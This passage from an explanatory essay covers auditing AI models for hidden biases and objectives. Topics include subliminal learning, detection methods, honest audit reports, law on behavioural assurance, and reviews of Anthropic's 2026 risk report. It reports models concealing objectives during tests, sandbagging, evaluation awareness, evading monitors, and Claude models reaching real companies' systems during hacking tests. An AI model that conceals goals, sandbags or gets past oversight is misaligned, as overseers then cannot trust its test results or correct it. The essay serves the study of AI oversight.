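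Somebody who inspected the lists would have found only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in an open Qwen model. Other researchers reproduced it in a version of Gemma. Researchers disagree about how widely it occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to training with LoRA adapters. If that is right, developers who update all of a model's weights may have less to worry about, but many use adapters because they take less compute to train.

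The shop would face this risk if the developer had another model write some of the training transcripts. If that model favoured Marlock, deleting every transcript that names the manufacturer might not remove the preference. Nobody has shown that a bias like this one would pass to the new model in the same way, but a search that finds nothing in the data can't rule it out. The developer would also need to know which model wrote the data and whether that model was sound.

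Comparing a model with the original it was trained from can sometimes reveal a trait hidden in the training data. Minder and colleagues examined a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. They compared its activations with the original model's on unrelated web text and recovered words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". From these results, their AI agent correctly identified the preference for cats. This was a single model with an unusually strong preference, but an inspector with both models could find the trait without knowing what to look for.

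| Method | What the inspector needs | What could remain after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison | Both sets of weights and a trustworthy original | A flaw already in the original, or a change too diffuse to interpret |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The suspect's activations, a clean related model and varied test prompts | A trigger unlike any test prompt, or a behaviour common in the matching prompts |
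| Differential auditing | A clean model trained in the same way and, for language models, hints about the inputs | A behaviour that the hints do not cover |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Permission to train the suspect, a guess at the behaviour and suitable controls | Any behaviour that nobody tested, or one that the examples resemble too little |
| Record of origin | Signed files and the publisher's key | Anything in the model when the publisher signed it |
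| Data inspection | The full training data and their sources | A trait passed on through data that look harmless |

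## What an audit report can claim

Suppose the developer of the shop's assistant hires auditors, who run several of these checks and find nothing wrong. The developer then sends the shop a summary: "Independent experts rigorously tested the assistant and confirmed that it is free of hidden bias." The auditors' records can't support that claim, but they may support weaker ones that are still useful.

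### Four ways to report a clean result

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The auditors found no problem | A record of what they ran, and on which version of the system |
| A problem of this kind occurs at most this often in this kind of use | A definition of the problem, a random sample of that use, a measured chance of recognising the problem, and grounds for thinking that the model behaves the same way in tests |
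| These methods would have found such a problem with this probability | Trials of the same methods on systems with planted problems, and on sound systems |
| The system is free of the problem | A proof that covers every permitted input, or records showing that the problem could never have got in |

The statement "the auditors found no problem" can be true even if they asked only one question, so its value depends on what else they disclose about the audit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much detail a report can include. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. An AI agent had found them in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search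 to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The search could still have missed an incident, either because the transcript was among the 98% that the first pass set aside or because Claude misjudged it. Finding all four known incidents is some evidence that the search works, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would also find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the search.

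Auditors can also report that they found nothing and that this is weak evidence. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes Apollo Research, an evaluation company, on its preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think the tests provided much evidence either way.

An audit report can state an upper limit on how often a problem occurs or a probability of detecting it, but neither claim implies the other. Thirty thousand unbiased replies to random customer questions put an upper limit on how often customers encounter a bias, but they don't limit what an attacker who knows the trigger can do. If a method finds nine of ten planted biases, that shows it is good at finding similar ones. It doesn't show how often a bias the method missed would affect customers.

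Auditors can sometimes justify the claim that a system is free of a problem, if the problem is narrow enough. For example, complete training records can show that a developer never used a particular customer's transcript in training. No comparable evidence exists for the claim that a system is free of hidden bias.

### Rewriting the summary

A defensible version of the developer's summary might read as follows, with invented figures:

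> The developer paid for this audit. Between 2 and 13 November 2026, the auditors examined version 3.1 of the assistant, with the system prompt and retrieval index in use on 2 November. They looked for replies that favoured a manufacturer without good reason. They replayed 30,000 customer questions, drawn at random from October's conversations, and reviewers found no such reply. To test the reviewers, the auditors mixed in 50 biased replies of their own, and the reviewers recognised 40. If the reviewers detect real bias at the same rate, and the assistant answers replayed questions as it answers customers, fewer than about one reply in 8,000 is biased in ordinary use (95% confidence). The auditors also applied their full set of methods to 20 copies of the assistant, ten of which had a planted bias. They identified seven of those ten and wrongly flagged one of the ten without a planted bias.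 They had no access to the weights or the training data. They did not test deliberate attempts to set off a bias, customers' saved memories or conversations during a sale. These results no longer apply once anyone changes the model, the system prompt or the retrieval index.

The limit of one in 8,000 comes from the rule of three, adjusted because the reviewers recognise only 80% of biased replies: 3/(30,000 × 0.8) = 0.0125%. The Marlock bias, at one conversation in 10,000, is just below that limit. The replay had about a 91% chance of exposing that bias, so the result is fairly strong evidence against it but doesn't rule it out.

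Each reader can use the trial on copies to work out the probability of a bias. Copies with a planted bias passed three times in ten and sound copies nine times in ten, so a clean result divides the odds of a bias by three. A shop that thought a bias 10% likely before the audit would then think it about 3.6% likely. The trial used only ten biased copies, however, so the audit's true sensitivity could be as low as 35%, which would make the shop's final estimate 7.4%. The auditors shouldn't choose the shop's starting estimate, because the shop may trust the developer more or less than they do.

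The long version is less reassuring, but the shop can see from it that it should ask for another test before the sale begins. Anthropic gave developers similar advice in November 2026, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. It advised them to check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty, and document the set-up so that others can repeat the test.

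### What the law asks for

Regulators read such reports too. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that AI laws rely on clean behavioural results for more than those results can show. Their argument runs:

1. Laws and official frameworks increasingly require evidence that advanced models lack dangerous properties, including hidden objectives.
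2. The evidence that developers supply comes mainly from behavioural tests.
3. A model that conceals an objective during a test leaves the same record as a model that has no such objective.
4. Behavioural tests therefore cannot verify that hidden objectives are absent, however well somebody runs them.
5. So the law should limit the weight of behavioural evidence, and developers should add evidence from inside the model.

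Under one definition, a safety claim is "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true.

The first premise overstates what the laws require. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. It doesn't mention hidden objectives or require anyone to show their absence. Seth and Sankarapu also cite Article 14, which requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output. That article concerns the use of a system's output, not a search for hidden contents, though they are right that it sets no standard for how faithful an explanation has to be.

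California's SB 53, passed in 2025, comes closer. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. Developers must describe their approach and summarise their assessments, but they don't have to prove that hidden behaviour is absent. Seth and Sankarapu's analysis of SB 53 lists two explicit requirements: a report describing how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, and the reporting of critical incidents within 15 days. They count the absence of hidden objectives among the claims that the law requires, though neither requirement mentions it. They also state that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties of SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. SB 53 dropped that bill's outside audits and shutdown requirement, but it has civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.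 It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer has a legal reason to avoid sentences like "confirmed to be free of hidden objectives".

The same problem affects their survey of 21 laws, frameworks and voluntary codes. They define an "audit gap" as a case where the accepted evidence assumes more access to a model than independent evaluators have. SB 53 accepts reports that developers base on behavioural tests and documents, so by this definition it has little or no gap. Their survey still gives the law its worst rating because they judge it by the claims they think it implies. Only two other entries get that rating, including the vetoed SB 1047.

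Most of their conclusion follows from a weaker first premise. Developers publish assessments that imply a model has no dangerous hidden tendencies, and officials and customers may well treat these assessments as verification. If so, it makes sense for the law to state what a behavioural test can establish.

The step from the third premise to the fourth is valid, since a model that conceals its objective perfectly passes every behavioural test. But many models conceal imperfectly, so passing a good behavioural test does make a hidden objective less likely. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for claims about bias and about capabilities that a model has, but these claims are hard to separate from claims about hidden objectives. A bias that needs a trigger, like the one towards Marlock, is as easy to miss as a hidden objective.

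### Whether internal evidence would be better

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot. A developer would state that its model reliably does something in a given context, such as refusing detailed help with biological weapons, and would support this with three kinds of internal evidence:

- **A probe** that recognises from the activations when a prompt calls for the behaviour, with an AUROC of at least 0.95.
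- **Activation patching**, which replaces activations with those from another input to see which components the behaviour depends on. Disabling those components would have to reduce refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- **A comparison** of the model before and after safety training, to show that the mechanism arose during that training.

An independent verifier would repeat all three inside a secure computing environment that keeps the weights sealed. An independent body would set the minimum thresholds, and the verifier would publish the result even if the check failed.

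Seth and Sankarapu largely agree with the possible objection that interpretability is too immature for this, which is why they want the pilot to be voluntary. They think probes and small-scale patching are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching of models above 405 billion is not yet practical in a secure environment. They derive the 0.95 threshold from a 2025 study in which probes detected 95–99% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Probes have done much worse elsewhere, for example on the model organisms that lied about their hidden goals. Seth and Sankarapu also cite Anthropic's first auditing game as a success for interpretability, but the difference between the winning teams and the losing one was access to the training data.

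They take more seriously the worry that internal evidence would become another unreliable form of assurance. A probe can work without detecting what the model uses, and a developer could train a model to pass the probe. They would therefore require three kinds of evidence that agree. That would make cheating harder, but all three could miss the same problem, since each looks for a mechanism the developer has already named.

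The pilot also excludes claims that can't be tested on a set of examples. It could support "this model refuses to help with biological weapons", but not "this model has no hidden objective", the claim that prompted the proposal. Seth and Sankarapu accept that the pilot may fail, and say that governments should then ask developers for narrower claims. That would be sensible even if the pilot succeeds. Seth and Sankarapu work at a company, Lexsi Labs, and demand for internal evidence would create business for any firm that sells interpretability tools, so the proposal should be examined closely, though not rejected for that reason.

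### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models that the company had on July 15, including an unreleased one more capable than Claude Mythos 5. One part concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them or with the organisation's decisions. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February, "very low, but higher than for previous models" in an April report on another model, Mythos Preview, and "low" in August. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic attributed the change since February to the recent hacking incidents.

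The rating doesn't mean that the models are free of misalignment. It rests on several separate claims, including these:

- Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing.
- Expected harm from known misalignment is low.
- Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
- Expected harm from unknown misalignment that is severe but depends on context is low.
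- Anthropic would probably limit the damage from known and context-dependent misalignment before it became catastrophic.

In the third claim, Anthropic says that misalignment that shows up across most situations is probably absent. In the fourth, which covers misalignment that appears only in some contexts and is therefore a hidden behaviour, it claims only that the expected *harm* is low. Limiting the fourth claim to harm is more defensible because broad tests have a fair chance of catching a pervasive problem but can easily miss a conditional one.

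The first claim supports much of the rest. Finding no serious misconduct is good evidence that there was little to find if models can't act covertly, but weak evidence if they can. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that evaluation awareness might be more common, and that context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful.

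Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect, and that models may understand its monitoring better than its researchers think. Anthropic is making tests more realistic by building them from real internal transcripts. It also intends to keep lines of argument that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in use.

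### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

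These findings are compatible. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with a statement about harm but rejected the idea that the evidence could confidently exclude misalignment, because they doubted the methods' sensitivity. A company that quoted only the agreement would mislead readers about the review.

Jurkovic and colleagues also set out the limits of their review. They call it "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked an argument and did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and the conclusions did not change during its review of the draft. METR had much more access, including extensive non-public data, when it reviewed another part of the same report, on the risk that AI speeds up AI research too far. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section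 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Safety without proof that the model is clean

A hidden inclination can cause serious harm only if the model has it, is capable of the harm, has the permissions it needs, and acts without anyone stopping it in time. The probability of harm is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. If these are 10%, 10%, 20% and 50%, the probability of harm is 0.1%. Even if the model certainly had the inclination, the probability of harm would be only 1%. An organisation can therefore have good grounds for using a model that it can't show to be free of hidden inclinations.

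**Limited capability** was the main reason for METR's agreement in October 2026 and part of its reasoning a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The argument weakens as models become more capable. It also depends on an absence claim, that the model lacks the dangerous ability, which can be wrong if the model sandbags or testers elicit its abilities poorly. But abilities are usually easier to test for than inclinations, because training a model on correct answers can bring out an ability.

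**Restricted permissions** are easier to check because they are in ordinary software outside the model. The shop could let a conventional program choose the machines that match a customer's needs and allow the assistant only to describe them. A bias could still affect the descriptions, but it couldn't remove a competitor from the list. Such restrictions fail if somebody sets them up wrongly. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

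Monitoring after release has the advantage that real users supply the triggers. Without having to suspect Marlock, the shop could compare how often the assistant recommends each manufacturer with how often that manufacturer's machines fit the customer's request. This works best when the bias affects the most customers. If the shop has 100,000 conversations a month, about ten mention Marlock in a normal month, too few to reveal much. During a sale, when half of all conversations mention Marlock, there would be more than 1,600 a day, and a strong bias could show up within a day.

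Real-world use without serious incidents can add to the evidence from tests. METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, and was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Monitoring works much better against harm that builds up over many attempts than against a single irreversible act. If a monitor catches 30% of attempts and its misses are independent, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. If one attempt is enough to cause the harm, the chance is 30%, and the alarm must also come early enough for someone to intervene. For this reason, Anthropic makes separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October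 2026 that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour.

These protections can also fail together. A more capable model may be able to do more damage, find more ways around its permissions and hide better from a monitor. In the invented example, if greater ability raised the last three probabilities from 10%, 20% and 50% to 50%, 60% and 80%, the probability of harm would rise from 0.1% to 2.4%, even if the model were no more likely to have the inclination. A safety argument of this kind therefore has to state the capabilities, permissions and monitoring it assumes, and somebody has to redo it when any of them changes.
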